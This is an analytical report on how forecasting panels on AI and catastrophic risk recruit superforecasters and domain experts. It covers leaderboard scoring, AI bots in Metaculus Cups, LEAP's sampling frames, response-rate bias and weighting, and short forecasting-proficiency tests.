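On the simple model above, luck would have little effect on a record of 900 questions. The top 0.1% figure is harder to interpret. It seems to refer to the best rank a person has reached, and luck inflates best-ever ranks. It also depends on who else is counted, because regular forecasters look exceptional on a site where most people made three forecasts and left.

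Activity counts for more in a track record than one might guess. Metaculus users earn points for accuracy, for beating the rest of the community and for forecasting early, and its tournament prizes grow with both the number of forecasts and their accuracy. Suppose one person beats the community by 10 points a question on 40 questions and another beats it by 4 points on 200. The second person wins by 800 points to 400, although the first was more accurate on each question. Schoenegger had made about 6,000 forecasts in a year and a half, or 11 a day. That many forecasts is good evidence of diligence, which a panel needs, but an organiser who wants one careful number on each of ten questions may be better off with someone who forecasts less often and more accurately.

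Ranking by average score has the opposite weakness. It favours people who answered a few questions and were lucky, so sites that use averages also set a minimum number of questions. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis of Metaculus data, ranked users for each question by their performance before it opened. Organisers can also take this precaution, which avoids picking people partly because they got that very question right. The analysis also points to a trade-off, since a smaller group has better forecasters but fewer of them to cancel out one another's errors.

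Bold forecasts can also beat honest ones when a leaderboard covers few questions, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose there are ten independent questions, each with a favourite that has a 90% chance of winning. An honest forecaster says 90% and a bold one says 100%. The honest forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.09 against 0.10. But there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that every favourite wins, in which case the bold forecaster gets a perfect score of zero and finishes ahead. Over 100 such questions, the bold forecaster finishes ahead only if four or fewer favourites lose, which has a probability of about 2%.

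Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, which punish overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), its synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, includes a survey of people who entered forecasting bots in an autumn 2025 tournament. Among the prize-winners, 47% of the top 15 had stopped their bots from giving extreme probabilities, compared with 29% of the bottom half, probably because a single confident mistake could erase a season's gains. So the scoring rule partly determines what kind of forecaster reaches the top of a table, and short contests under the Brier score leave the most room for forecasters who gamble on extreme probabilities.

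The RAND Forecasting Initiative also has a Pro programme. Its platform began as Foretell, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and later became INFER. Pineda set out the programme's early requirements in *Foretell’s Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*: regular participation, and better accuracy than the crowd's median on most scored questions. The accuracy requirement is a low bar, because a forecaster exactly as good as the crowd's median has an even chance of beating it on each question and so would pass about half the time.

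INFER later offered Pros $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours' work. It also reserved 10 to 15 places for newcomers who had done well on sites such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open, according to INFER's *Pro Forecasters*. Forecasters move between platforms, so an organiser who recruits Pros from one and superforecasters from another may be inviting many of the same people, which would make agreement between the two groups weaker evidence than it seems.

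### Do the very best forecasters worry more about AI?

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group known for winning team competitions on INFER and Foretell. In September 2022, it estimated on the Effective Altruism Forum that misaligned AI had a 25% chance of taking over by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe prevented people from building such systems. The XPT's superforecasters gave 2% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 0.38% for extinction. These figures are not directly comparable, because an AI takeover need not kill anyone and Samotsvety's figure is conditional. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

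After FRI announced the XPT results, one commenter pointed to Samotsvety, the Metaculus crowd and Peter Wildeford, a well-known individual forecaster. All three had given higher estimates of catastrophic risk from AI than the average superforecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander, who ran a forecasting contest in 2023, had singled out the first two, and possibly Wildeford, as entrants who seemed to be strong year after year. The commenter thought there was a decent chance that some groups reliably beat superforecasters and that these groups are more worried about AI. If so, the XPT's superforecaster median for AI risk is probably too low.

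The commenter acknowledged that there are very few cases, that they are the ones Alexander noticed, and that someone who already held higher estimates, as the commenter did, would be inclined to notice them too. The three cases may also not be separate, because Wildeford is a Metaculus Pro, and a good forecaster's views will appear in both their own record and the crowd's.

The community effect is the hardest to dismiss. Metaculus profiles three of its Pros on its website. Wildeford co-founded Rethink Priorities and a think tank on AI policy. Another worked on global catastrophic risks at Coefficient Giving, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism. The third contributed to an epidemic forecasting project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was a centre of research on existential risk. Metaculus chose whom to profile, so these three may not be typical. Still, people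 in these circles tend to read the same arguments about AI and to take up forecasting. That would produce a link between ranking high and worrying about AI even if accuracy had nothing to do with it.

The influence may also run the other way, with good forecasters looking into AI, finding the arguments convincing and then joining the community. A list of names can't settle this. A better test would choose forecasters by a rule fixed in advance, such as everyone with 200 resolved questions and a score above some threshold. It would ask them all the same AI question, including those who have never published an opinion on it, and compare the answers of people inside and outside the community. Without such a test, the argument is a reason to doubt that all skilled forecasters agree with the XPT's superforecasters, but only a weak reason to think that the better ones give higher estimates.

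### AI systems on the leaderboard

An organiser can no longer assume that a good rank on a forecasting site belongs to a person, as they could until a few years ago. Metaculus now runs tournaments for bots and also lets them enter contests with humans. Its bot tournament in early 2026 scored 173 bots, 111 of them from outside Metaculus, on 297 questions.

Bots can be compared directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, held each season. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of one Metaculus bot in each of three Cups. All three bots combined a general-purpose language model with a news search service.

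| Metaculus Cup | The bot's rank among all entrants | Its rank among those who answered over 75% of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bots finished in the top 3% to 7% of all entrants but below the middle of the committed ones. Each bot's rank is the same in both columns, so everyone who beat it had answered more than three quarters of the questions. In the Spring 2026 Cup, more than a thousand less active people finished behind the bot. Much of the bots' success against the full field may therefore come from continuing to answer questions when many people stopped or skipped them. The same applies to the humans near the top, and we can now learn little about a person from a place in the top 5% if a bot can get there by answering everything competently.

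These figures don't establish that an AI won a Metaculus Cup in 2026, as some have claimed. Metaculus's own bot came 33rd in the spring, but outside teams also enter bots in Metaculus tournaments, so one of those could still have won. The synthesis says only that the top bots in recent Cups have finished both above and below top human forecasters, and it warns that the small number of questions makes this noisy. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the number of questions at about fifty. On the simple model above, skill would account for only a third of the variance in scores over fifty questions. Even a confirmed win would show that the best bots are competitive, but not that the winner is the best forecaster in the field, because the more bots that enter, the more likely it is that one of them has a lucky season.

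Longer comparisons had favoured the humans. A team of Metaculus Pros beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The bots' scores relative to the Pros were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where zero would be a tie. The second result could have been chance, as its 95% interval ran from −18.8 to 1. These results are more than a year old, and language models have improved a great deal since. Metaculus's straight-line projection has simple bots overtaking its Pros around June 2027, and a similar projection from FRI's benchmark has AI matching superforecasters around November 2026. Astral Codex Ten judged that the very best humans were still ahead but expected parity in about six months. Some top superforecasters quoted there were no longer confident they could beat the bots.

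Human scores have also become harder to interpret, because people use language models too. The synthesis cites an experiment with 991 participants in which access to an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28%. A good rank in 2026 may reflect a person's own judgement, skilful use of a chatbot, or a habit of copying its answers. The leaderboard doesn't show which, although written explanations and a supervised test might. For some panels the difference doesn't matter, because forecasters can use the same tools there. It matters a lot if the organiser wants independent opinions, because people who consulted the same model may all give much the same answer.

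Records from the IARPA tournament predate useful language models, so the forecasts behind them came from people. But a superforecaster who qualified in 2013 and hasn't kept a public score since has shown skill at forecasting the politics of that period, and an organiser can only guess how much of that skill remains.

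## How have later panels recruited domain experts?

Domain experts can't be selected by forecasting score, as superforecasters are. The XPT recruited its experts largely through an open call, so nobody could say whom they represented. Later panels have mostly started from a sampling frame, a list of candidates that the organisers draw up by a written rule, so they know whom they asked and who didn't reply.

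FRI has used sampling frames for two large projects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, which began in June 2025 and surveys the same people about once a month. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a single long survey about AI and the US economy, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. AI Impacts had been using a sampling frame to survey machine-learning researchers for years before either project.

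### Who goes on the list

AI Impacts has the simplest rule. It emails people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), has answers from 2,778 researchers, up from 738 the year before. The rule is easy to repeat and doesn't require anyone to judge who is eminent. A doctoral student with one accepted paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory. But the rule misses people who don't publish at these conferences, including most economists and policy researchers and many engineers at AI companies.

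As Murphy and colleagues point out, a one-off survey also can't track how opinions change, so LEAP repeatedly surveys the same people.

LEAP's organisers also wanted a different population, the "prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". They divided these experts into four groups and wrote separate rules for each.

To find computer scientists, they searched a publications database for papers on AI and computer vision since 2012 with at least 30 citations. They took the 200 authors with the most citations, then another 100 who had first published within the past 12 years, ranked by citations per year so that newer papers were not at a disadvantage. They also invited lead authors whose papers had the best reviews at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. To rank those papers, they multiplied each reviewer's rating by the reviewer's stated confidence and divided the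 sum by *N*^0.9, where *N* is the number of reviewers. Compared with a plain average, which divides by *N*, this scores a paper with four reviews about 3% higher than a paper with three reviews and the same average.

The economists came mainly from a list of people who had written about AI and technological change, again ranked by citations per year. The organisers invited the top 300 they could contact, plus 57 highly cited authors on growth and innovation (a clerical error raised this from the intended 50). Anyone on these two lists needed at least 400 citations or a post at a top-50 institution. Another 60 came from the U.S. Economic Experts Panel, a group of leading economists the Clark Center polls regularly.

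Industry experts were harder to identify. The organisers looked for named contributors to the models of leading AI laboratories, and for technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. They wanted 550 people from the well-funded companies but could identify only 370, because companies don't publish staff directories. Think tanks do publish them, so the policy group was simpler to recruit from. The organisers randomly chose five research staff from each of 62 think tanks or AI programmes within them.

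Two smaller sources supplemented these lists: *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI for 2023 and 2024, which had 173 names between them, and recommendations from people already invited.

The economic study set stricter conditions. An economist needed a doctorate in economics or a related field, a job as an economist with an organisation in an OECD country, and either a post at a top-100 institution or enough citations: 1,000 for the well-known economists and 300 for the others. Within those limits the organisers wanted about 50 people from each of three sub-populations:

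- **Economists of AI** had written at least one paper or book on AI's economic implications. Using machine learning as a statistical tool did not count.
- **Economists of growth and technology** had published on either subject.
- **Well-known economists** met at least one of several tests of eminence, such as a Nobel Prize, a place among the 1,000 top authors in a standard ranking, a senior post at an economic agency or membership of the U.S. Economic Experts Panel.

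The organisers used an AI agent with a web search tool to help check thousands of careers against these rules. An early version let some ineligible people through, so after the survey closed they ran a better one, added information that human assistants had collected, and removed anyone who didn't qualify. This reduced the number of economists from 90 to 69. The organisers filtered people by their careers and not their forecasts, so the removals shouldn't have favoured any view. Still, finishing the filtering before collecting answers would have been better, and would have spared 21 people about eight hours' work each.

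### Response rates and pay

Most people on these lists didn't take part. The table compares the panels, with the XPT included for contrast.

| Panel | Experts invited | Experts who completed a survey | Response rate | What the organisers asked for | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | unknown | 80 joined | unknown | at least 3 hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks | $2,000 to $10,000 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | about 18,500 | 2,778 | about 15% | one survey | a payment unrelated to accuracy |
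| LEAP | 4,013 | 280 | 7% | 30 to 40 minutes a month | $2,000 a year, plus prizes |
| Economic study | 4,866 | 147 | 3% | one survey of about 8 hours | $100 an hour, plus prizes |

(The LEAP rate assumes that everyone on the final list received an invitation. AI Impacts' 2022 survey had a response rate of about 17%.)

The response rate falls as the work increases, although the panels also approached different people. To reduce the work, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave each participant a random subset of the questions. This only works with a big sample. If the economic study had divided its questions among 69 economists in the same way, some questions would have had only a handful of answers.

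LEAP is usually described as having 339 experts, not 280. The 280 figure probably leaves out people recommended by other participants, because they were never on the original lists. The organisers invited 172 such people, and including them would raise the response rate to only about 8%. The organisers also moved people between groups to match their current jobs, after which the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

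Response rates within LEAP varied by profession. About 11% of the policy researchers on the list completed a survey, compared with 8.5% of the computer scientists, 8.5% of the economists and 3.5% of the industry staff. The economic study had even more trouble recruiting from industry. It sent roughly 2,200 invitations to people at AI companies, some of them duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. The low response from industry matters more if the people building the most advanced systems know something that outsiders don't.

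The study had the least success recruiting famous economists. Its organisers invited every Nobel laureate in economics, all current and former members of the U.S. Economic Experts Panel, and 200 of the highest-ranked authors at American institutions, but only two of these people ended up in the final sample. A fee of $500 to $1,000 for a day's work is unlikely to tempt a Nobel laureate, and it's not obvious that any affordable fee would.

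Superforecasters were much easier to recruit. LEAP invited 67 through Good Judgment Inc and got 60, a 90% response rate. The economic study approached 54 through FRI's existing contacts, and 38 completed the survey. Recruiting through a network works well when the organiser already knows its members and they like forecasting. It also means FRI's projects may be drawing repeatedly on the same few dozen superforecasters, so agreement between superforecaster medians in two FRI studies is not really a replication.

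LEAP pays experts $166.67 per survey and superforecasters $83.33. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90, so experts earned about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56. Both hourly figures are somewhat too high because the timer stopped whenever people left the survey page. LEAP also gives prizes for well-argued explanations and for accuracy under proper scoring rules, while AI Impacts gave no prizes for accuracy. The economic study offered its experts ten $500 prizes for explanations.

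Keeping experts seems easier than finding them, at least when the work comes in small pieces. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) received responses from 277 experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, in April and May 2026. Even if that includes all 60 superforecasters, at least 204 of a possible 339 experts, or 60%, completed both. By contrast, about half of the XPT's experts left within four months.

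### Who replies

With a sampling frame, organisers can use public information to compare the people who answered with the people they invited. FRI did this for LEAP and for the economists in its economic study.

| Characteristic | Share of the list | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| **LEAP experts** | | |
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% |
| Works at a top AI laboratory | 18% | 8% |
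| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% |
| **Economists in the economic study** | | |
| More than 20 years' experience | 57% | 26% |
| Based in North America | 55% | 35% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 26% | 10% |
| No article in the top tier of journals | 44% | 63% |

People with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as others to end up in LEAP, since (28/14) / (72/86) ≈ 2.4. By the same calculation, people at top laboratories were about 0.4 times as likely as everyone else. Among the economists, those with more than 20 years' experience were about a quarter as likely to take part as those with less experience.

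The result for effective altruism needs careful interpretation because Murphy and colleagues deliberately used a broad definition, which covers anyone who works on AI safety or catastrophic risk and anyone whose employer has ever had funding from the movement. Many people who meet it would not call themselves effective altruists. Still, the pattern resembles that of the XPT, where experts were far more likely than superforecasters to have been to an EA meetup. The organisers built a list so that their own contacts would not determine whom they asked, but people who already worried about AI were still more willing to spend time forecasting it.

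LEAP's most-cited computer scientists averaged 120,000 citations, not far below the average of 148,000 for those invited. But respondents in the economic study were clearly less prominent than the people on the list.

AI Impacts' surveys also give mixed evidence on whether respondents differ from non-respondents. The journal version of the 2023 survey reports that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But in an earlier survey, published in 2018, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents. Researchers with either trait tended to be more optimistic about when human-level AI would arrive, so the skew probably affected that survey's estimate.

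None of these comparisons can show what the non-respondents would have forecast. An organiser could find out a little by picking 50 of them at random and offering each a large fee to answer one question. If their median was close to the panel's, the low response rate would be much less worrying.

### Correcting for the people who didn't reply

Both FRI projects try to correct the imbalance by giving some people's forecasts more weight than others'. LEAP uses raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking adjusts the weights until the panel matches the list on one characteristic, does the same for each of the others in turn, and repeats the cycle until all of them roughly match.

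If LEAP adjusted only for support for effective altruism, each supporter would get a weight of 14/28 = 0.5, because supporters make up 28% of the panel but 14% of the list. Everyone else would get 86/72 ≈ 1.19. By the same calculation, someone at a top AI laboratory would get 18/8 = 2.25. LEAP also adjusts for age, experience, gender, continent, education and area of expertise.

The weights made no meaningful difference to LEAP's headline results. This is mildly reassuring, because if halving the influence of one over-represented group leaves the medians unchanged, that group can't have been driving them.

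Karger and colleagues weighted the economists by experience and continent, but not by citations. They describe the overall effect as minimal, and forecasts of economic growth became only a little more conservative. Forecasts of how many people will be in the labour force changed more. They class those differences as moderate to large, though well within the experts' own uncertainty. The other groups were too small to weight, and Karger and colleagues warn that the results for those groups describe only the people who took part.

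Weighting works only if people who answered think like similar people who didn't. A weight of 2.25 makes each laboratory employee on the panel stand in for colleagues who didn't answer the email. Those colleagues may have been busier, more senior, or bound by stricter rules about what they could say to outsiders, and any of these differences could be associated with a different view of AI.

A worst-case calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that 7% of the people on a list reply, and 30% of those expect some event by 2040. Among everyone on the list, the share who expect it could be as low as

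0.07 × 0.30 ≈ 2%,

if no non-respondent does, or as high as

0.07 × 0.30 + 0.93 ≈ 95%,

if they all do. Nobody thinks either extreme is likely. But the data alone don't rule them out, and the job of narrowing the range falls to the assumption that silent experts resemble the ones who spoke up. For the XPT, which has no response rate, even this calculation is impossible.

### Small and secretive fields

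Recruiting from lists works best in large fields where people publish under their own names, such as AI and economics. It is harder for biological and nuclear risk, and the XPT had only 12 specialists in each. The Forecasting Research Institute has since run separate panels on both subjects. It released the biological study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, on 1 July 2025.

A small field may yield too few panellists. If it has 200 recognised specialists and 7% of them reply, the panel has 14 members. Secrecy also makes experts hard to identify. Someone who has spent 20 years assessing weapons programmes for a government may know more than any professor but have almost no public record. Biologists sometimes withhold details of how a pathogen could be made more dangerous, because publishing them could help an attacker. Ranking authors by citations would find leading virologists and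 historians of the Cold War, but would miss many of the people who know how an attack or an accidental launch might happen.

Panels can recruit through personal recommendations, since specialists in a small field tend to know one another. But specialists may recommend their friends, who probably agree with them. To reduce this risk, LEAP's organisers asked each person making recommendations to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Any panel in a small field could easily do the same.

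LEAP's filter for recommended people would transfer less well. Those who didn't meet the rules for one of the main lists needed 1,000 citations, or 300 if they were doctoral students or postgraduate researchers. The filter did little harm in LEAP, since it excluded only seven of the people who enrolled, and those who remained had 11.6 years' experience on average. In nuclear security, the same threshold could exclude a retired missile officer. An organiser would have to look at job histories instead, which takes more judgement and is harder for outsiders to check. A panel that depends on recommendations also no longer represents a known population, so its median again describes only the people who took part.

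### Do citations predict forecasting accuracy?

Readers can see from a good list whom the panel is meant to represent and how many of those people replied. Every rule above selects for eminence, employment or output, and the organisers chose those rules because policymakers already listen to such people. That is a sensible basis for a survey of expert opinion, but it isn't evidence that the people selected forecast well.

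Citation counts are an odd measure even of expertise. The median author in LEAP's initial group from the publications database had about 138,000 citations and an h-index of 55, meaning 55 papers with at least 55 citations each. That h-index requires only 3,025 citations, so most of the others must come from a few very popular papers, many of which probably had several authors. It's not clear why helping to write one of the most-used papers in machine learning should make someone better at estimating how much electricity AI will use in 2030. The database search also covered topics such as earthquake warnings and mapping mineral deposits, so a high count may not reflect work on the kind of AI that LEAP asks about.

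AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows that a large, well-defined sample can still produce inconsistent forecasts. Respondents forecast both high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour, when machines can do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. In the 2022 survey the gap was wider, with dates of 2060 and 2164.

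Respondents may have pictured "occupations" more concretely than "tasks", or thought of jobs such as priest or athlete that people want a human to do. Whatever the reason, thousands of published researchers gave answers 69 years apart to questions that ought to have had nearly the same answer. Expertise in how AI systems work evidently doesn't guarantee a stable view of when they will reach a given level of capability, and inviting more experts from the same list would not have fixed the inconsistency.

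LEAP could eventually test whether citations predict accuracy, because it has citation counts for most of its academics and will score their forecasts as questions resolve. The test will be harder than it sounds, since almost everyone on the panel has a strong publication record. Suppose that citations and accuracy have a correlation of 0.3 among all AI researchers, with citations measured on a logarithmic scale. If the spread of citations on the panel is half as wide, the correlation there drops to

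(0.3 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.3² + 0.3² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.16.

With 76 computer scientists, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.12, so a correlation of 0.16 would be hard to distinguish from zero. To find out whether the citation rule selects better forecasters, FRI would have to score some researchers who don't meet it, such as those with ordinary conference papers and a few dozen citations.

LEAP has a comparison group without expert credentials. About 1,400 members of the public have taken part, many of them from an initial round of roughly 2,600 invitations. FRI recruited them through CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid research participants, and weighted their answers to match the US population. Most had already stuck with demanding FRI projects that lasted several weeks, so the organisers had in effect screened them for diligence. This makes them a poor guide to what ordinary Americans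 think about AI, but a better comparison for testing expertise than a random sample would be. If the experts forecast better than this group, the organisers can be more confident that the difference came from knowledge of the subject and not just from diligence.

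## Can a short test replace a track record?

When LEAP's organisers sent the invitations, they had citation counts for most of their academics but no forecasting scores for any of them. Most specialists have never entered a forecasting tournament, and building a record would take them most of a year. A test that picked out good forecasters in an afternoon would be very useful, especially for a panel whose questions won't resolve for decades.

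Atanasov and Himmelstein sort measures of forecasting skill into five types, roughly from most to least correlated with accuracy: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour on the platform (such as how often someone updates), psychological tests, and expertise (including degrees, publications and knowledge quizzes). A psychological test is therefore probably a worse guide than a track record but a better one than a CV, which organisers of expert panels mostly use now.

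### What a candidate does in the hour

FRI's researchers have developed a one-hour test for this purpose that combines reasoning problems with real forecasting questions. Mark Himmelstein, Sophie Ma Zhu and colleagues first posted a preprint about it, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, in November 2024.

The project tried out a longer set of reasoning tasks, which take about 103 minutes in total (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*). In a denominator neglect task, for example, people choose between a draw with 7 winning tickets in 100 and one with 1 in 10. Many prefer the first, although the second has better odds. In Bayesian updating tasks, people revise a probability as evidence arrives. Cognitive reflection problems have a tempting wrong answer. In other tasks, people continue a number series or complete a visual pattern.

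The set also includes the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests whether people's probabilities are consistent with one another. For instance, the chance of a drought and a famine can't exceed the chance of the drought alone. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, found that the scale predicted accuracy in three tournaments better than any other trait or demographic measure they used. Coherence is attractive for long-horizon panels because you can check it without waiting for outcomes. A panellist who gives extinction by 2050 a higher chance than extinction by 2100 has made a mistake whatever happens. But two panellists can coherently give 0.1% and 30% for the same risk, so coherence alone doesn't show which of them to believe.

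The forecasting questions are about quantities. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, gives the example of the percentage change in US food prices over the year to May 2024. The candidate enters five numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being at or below the lowest number, and chances of 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of being at or below the others, in ascending order.

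The project measures accuracy with the S-score, a proper scoring rule for answers of this kind, where lower totals are better. In its standard form, the penalty is *p* times the distance if the outcome lies above the candidate's number for probability *p*, and (1 − *p*) times the distance if it lies below. Suppose a candidate is 95% sure that food prices will rise by 4% or less. A rise of 5% gives a penalty of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and a rise of 3% gives a penalty of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. To make errors on petrol prices comparable with errors on percentages, Setti and colleagues divide each error by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values.

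The test is partly a small track record, because it includes forecasts as well as puzzles. The organiser can score the puzzles immediately, but the forecasts took at least a month to resolve in the project's main study.

### What the 75% refers to

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that test scores explain 75% of the variance in average accuracy between forecasters, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.75 ≈ 0.87. This doesn't mean that the test removes three quarters of the uncertainty about any particular event.

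Even a correlation this high leaves each candidate's accuracy quite uncertain. If scores follow a normal curve, the best estimate for someone who scores one standard deviation above the mean on the test is an accuracy 0.87 standard deviations above the mean. But the 95% range runs from about −0.1 to 1.9, or from slightly below average to excellent.

The project's main study had 1,194 participants. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,147, recruited online, with an average age of 43. The 75% presumably describes this group or one much like it. Some participants misunderstood the task and entered numbers in descending order, or numbers that rose and then fell. People who make such mistakes get terrible accuracy scores, which add a lot to the variance. A reasoning test should spot many of them easily, but it is much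 harder to tell a good forecaster from a very good one.

Setti and colleagues describe seven weekly surveys, the last a month before the questions resolved, so the longest forecasts looked only about ten weeks ahead. The analysis used answers from surveys 2, 4 and 6 to predict accuracy in surveys 1 and 7, which means the survey 1 forecasts came before the answers used to predict them. That is a reasonable way to look for a stable trait, but it can't show whether this year's score predicts accuracy next year, let alone in 2050.

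The format of the questions also mattered a lot. Zhu and colleagues asked people for both quantities and probabilities, such as the chance that the rouble would end the month within a given range. Accuracy in the three middle rounds of forecasting explained 66% of the variance in opening- and closing-round accuracy when people gave quantities, but only 17% when they gave probabilities. The correlation between people's accuracy in the opening and closing rounds was 0.58 for quantities and 0.26 for probabilities.

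Zhu and colleagues used simulated forecasts to examine how this could happen. When a quantity ends up about where most people expect, scores for probability forecasts bunch together. When it ends up somewhere surprising, only poor forecasters who made a lucky extreme guess get perfect scores. Forecasters answer extinction questions with probabilities, so the 75% is probably much too optimistic for those questions.

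*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also compares test-takers with superforecasters. The top 20% forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, and two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. An organiser who admitted only the top quarter would therefore turn away a third of superforecasters. Either superforecasters' skill is more common than their title suggests, or a few questions about the next couple of months give them little chance to show it. The original tournament rewarded frequent updating, which a one-hour test doesn't allow.

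### Choosing the next test from earlier answers

Most candidates don't need every task. If someone has already failed several easy problems, a hard one adds little information. Adaptive testing, which some university admissions exams use, bases the choice of each new task on the candidate's results so far.

Merkle and colleagues treat each short cognitive test as if it were one exam question. In their model, a person with ability *θ* gets an expected score, between 0 and 1, of

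1 / (1 + e^−(*β* + *αθ*)),

where *β* is the test's easiness and *α* is how sharply it separates people. The average person has *θ* = 0, and each unit is one standard deviation. Suppose that an easy test has *β* = 2 and *α* = 2. Someone one unit below average should score 0.50, an average person 0.88, someone one unit above 0.98 and someone two units above 0.998. The test separates weak candidates from average ones very well, but barely separates the good from the outstanding.

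The procedure starts every candidate on the test that gives the most information about someone of average ability. It then estimates the candidate's ability, picks the remaining test that is most informative at that level, and repeats. It can also divide each test's information by the minutes it takes, which puts quick tests first.

In a pilot, 170 people whom the researchers recruited on Facebook took the full set and forecast 15 quantities. The researchers compared all the tests with two shorter selections. (Lower S-scores are better, so the correlations are really negative.)

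| Tests | Approximate time | Correlation with accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest informative tests | 17 minutes | 0.61 | 37% |
| The same, plus visual patterns and abstract reasoning | 38 minutes | 0.67 | 45% |
| Full set | 103 minutes | 0.70 | 49% |

About eight months later, the main study repeated the exercise with 1,194 people and 36 questions. The correlation was again about 0.67, so the pilot's result didn't depend on its particular participants or on the markets being quiet that month.

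Merkle and colleagues tested the adaptive version only in simulation, using the stored scores of 146 pilot participants who had finished everything and entering each score when the procedure selected that test. The correlation passed 0.5 after a single denominator neglect test and levelled off at around 60 minutes. The procedure chose nearly the same order of tests for everyone, and they suggest that a fixed order might be enough. Most of the time saved therefore came from dropping slow or uninformative tests, and an organiser could save that time with a paper questionnaire.

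### Tests against early results

A research team competing in IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a follow-up to the tournaments that produced the superforecasters, compared people's test scores with their forecasting accuracy. In 2018, the team gave 1,939 volunteers a 51-minute set of tests covering reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Only 326 of them made at least five forecasts. Among those 326, test scores together with age, gender and education explained 14% of the variance in accuracy between people. In 2019, the team gave a shorter, 36-item set to 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the figure was 11%.

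In both years, past performance was a better predictor than the tests after only 20 questions had resolved. By 80 questions, a model that combined performance, tests and background explained 57% of the variance among the volunteers and 35% among the paid workers. "Performance" here includes activity as well as accuracy. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made was a better predictor than their accuracy until about 40 questions had resolved.

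Tests worked better as a way to weight forecasts. In 2018, the team made its crowd forecast more accurate by giving more weight to people with promising test scores and backgrounds. Adding their past accuracy to the weighting improved the forecast only slightly further that year, but it helped more in 2019. In both years, most of the benefit came from using some reasonable measure of skill, and making that measure more sophisticated added little.

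The 14% and 11% are far below the 45% or so that Merkle and colleagues found with cognitive tests alone. The studies differed in many ways, but the question format is an obvious possible reason for the gap, because the competition asked for probabilities. The competition's forecasters also chose which questions to answer, and the 2018 group had volunteered for a geopolitical tournament, which few people do unless they enjoy such problems. An existential-risk panel also asks keen, self-selected people for probabilities, so the lower figures seem a better starting guess, though even these come from questions that stayed open for only two or three months on average.

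### Would it work on an expert panel?

No existential-risk or AI panel is documented as having used such a test to admit or weight its members. The XPT's application survey included forecasting questions, but the organisers' account of their selection process mentions only careers and publications. FRI was behind both *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* and LEAP, which began seven months after the paper appeared. LEAP still selected experts by citations, jobs and recommendations, and its weights adjust for characteristics such as age and employer, not forecasting ability.

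LEAP had a good reason not to screen people this way. It set out to represent the experts policymakers consult, and policymakers will keep consulting famous economists even if they do badly on number puzzles. Testing members after they join would keep those experts on the panel. The organisers could then publish the usual median next to one that gives more weight to high scorers, so readers could see whether the weighting changed the forecast.

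The weighted median might not mean much, though, because the project developed its tests on the general public. Most computer scientists and economists on these panels have spent years passing exams in mathematics. Many would get nearly everything right, so their scores would bunch at the top. A test that predicts accuracy well among the public would therefore predict it less well among them. Similarly, education was the best background predictor of accuracy among the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's volunteers but didn't help predict it among the paid workers, probably because only 11% of the workers had a degree. Education also varies little on an expert panel, where nearly everyone has a degree.

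Merkle and colleagues found that their tests generally gave more information about people of below-average ability. Their scoring also caps results at the best score in the pilot, so it can't show how far an exceptional person exceeds it. Harder problems would help, but someone would have to calibrate them on a large group of experts. Merkle and colleagues call their pilot of 170 people small for this kind of model, and the XPT had only 80 experts. One of the most efficient quick tests measures English vocabulary, which would be unfair to experts who work mainly in another language.

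A very low score would still be informative. An experienced virologist who prefers a 7 in 100 chance to a 1 in 10 chance may know a lot about pathogens and still be bad at turning that knowledge into probabilities. So the test would be more useful for finding a few experts who need training, or whose estimates need checking, than for ranking the rest.

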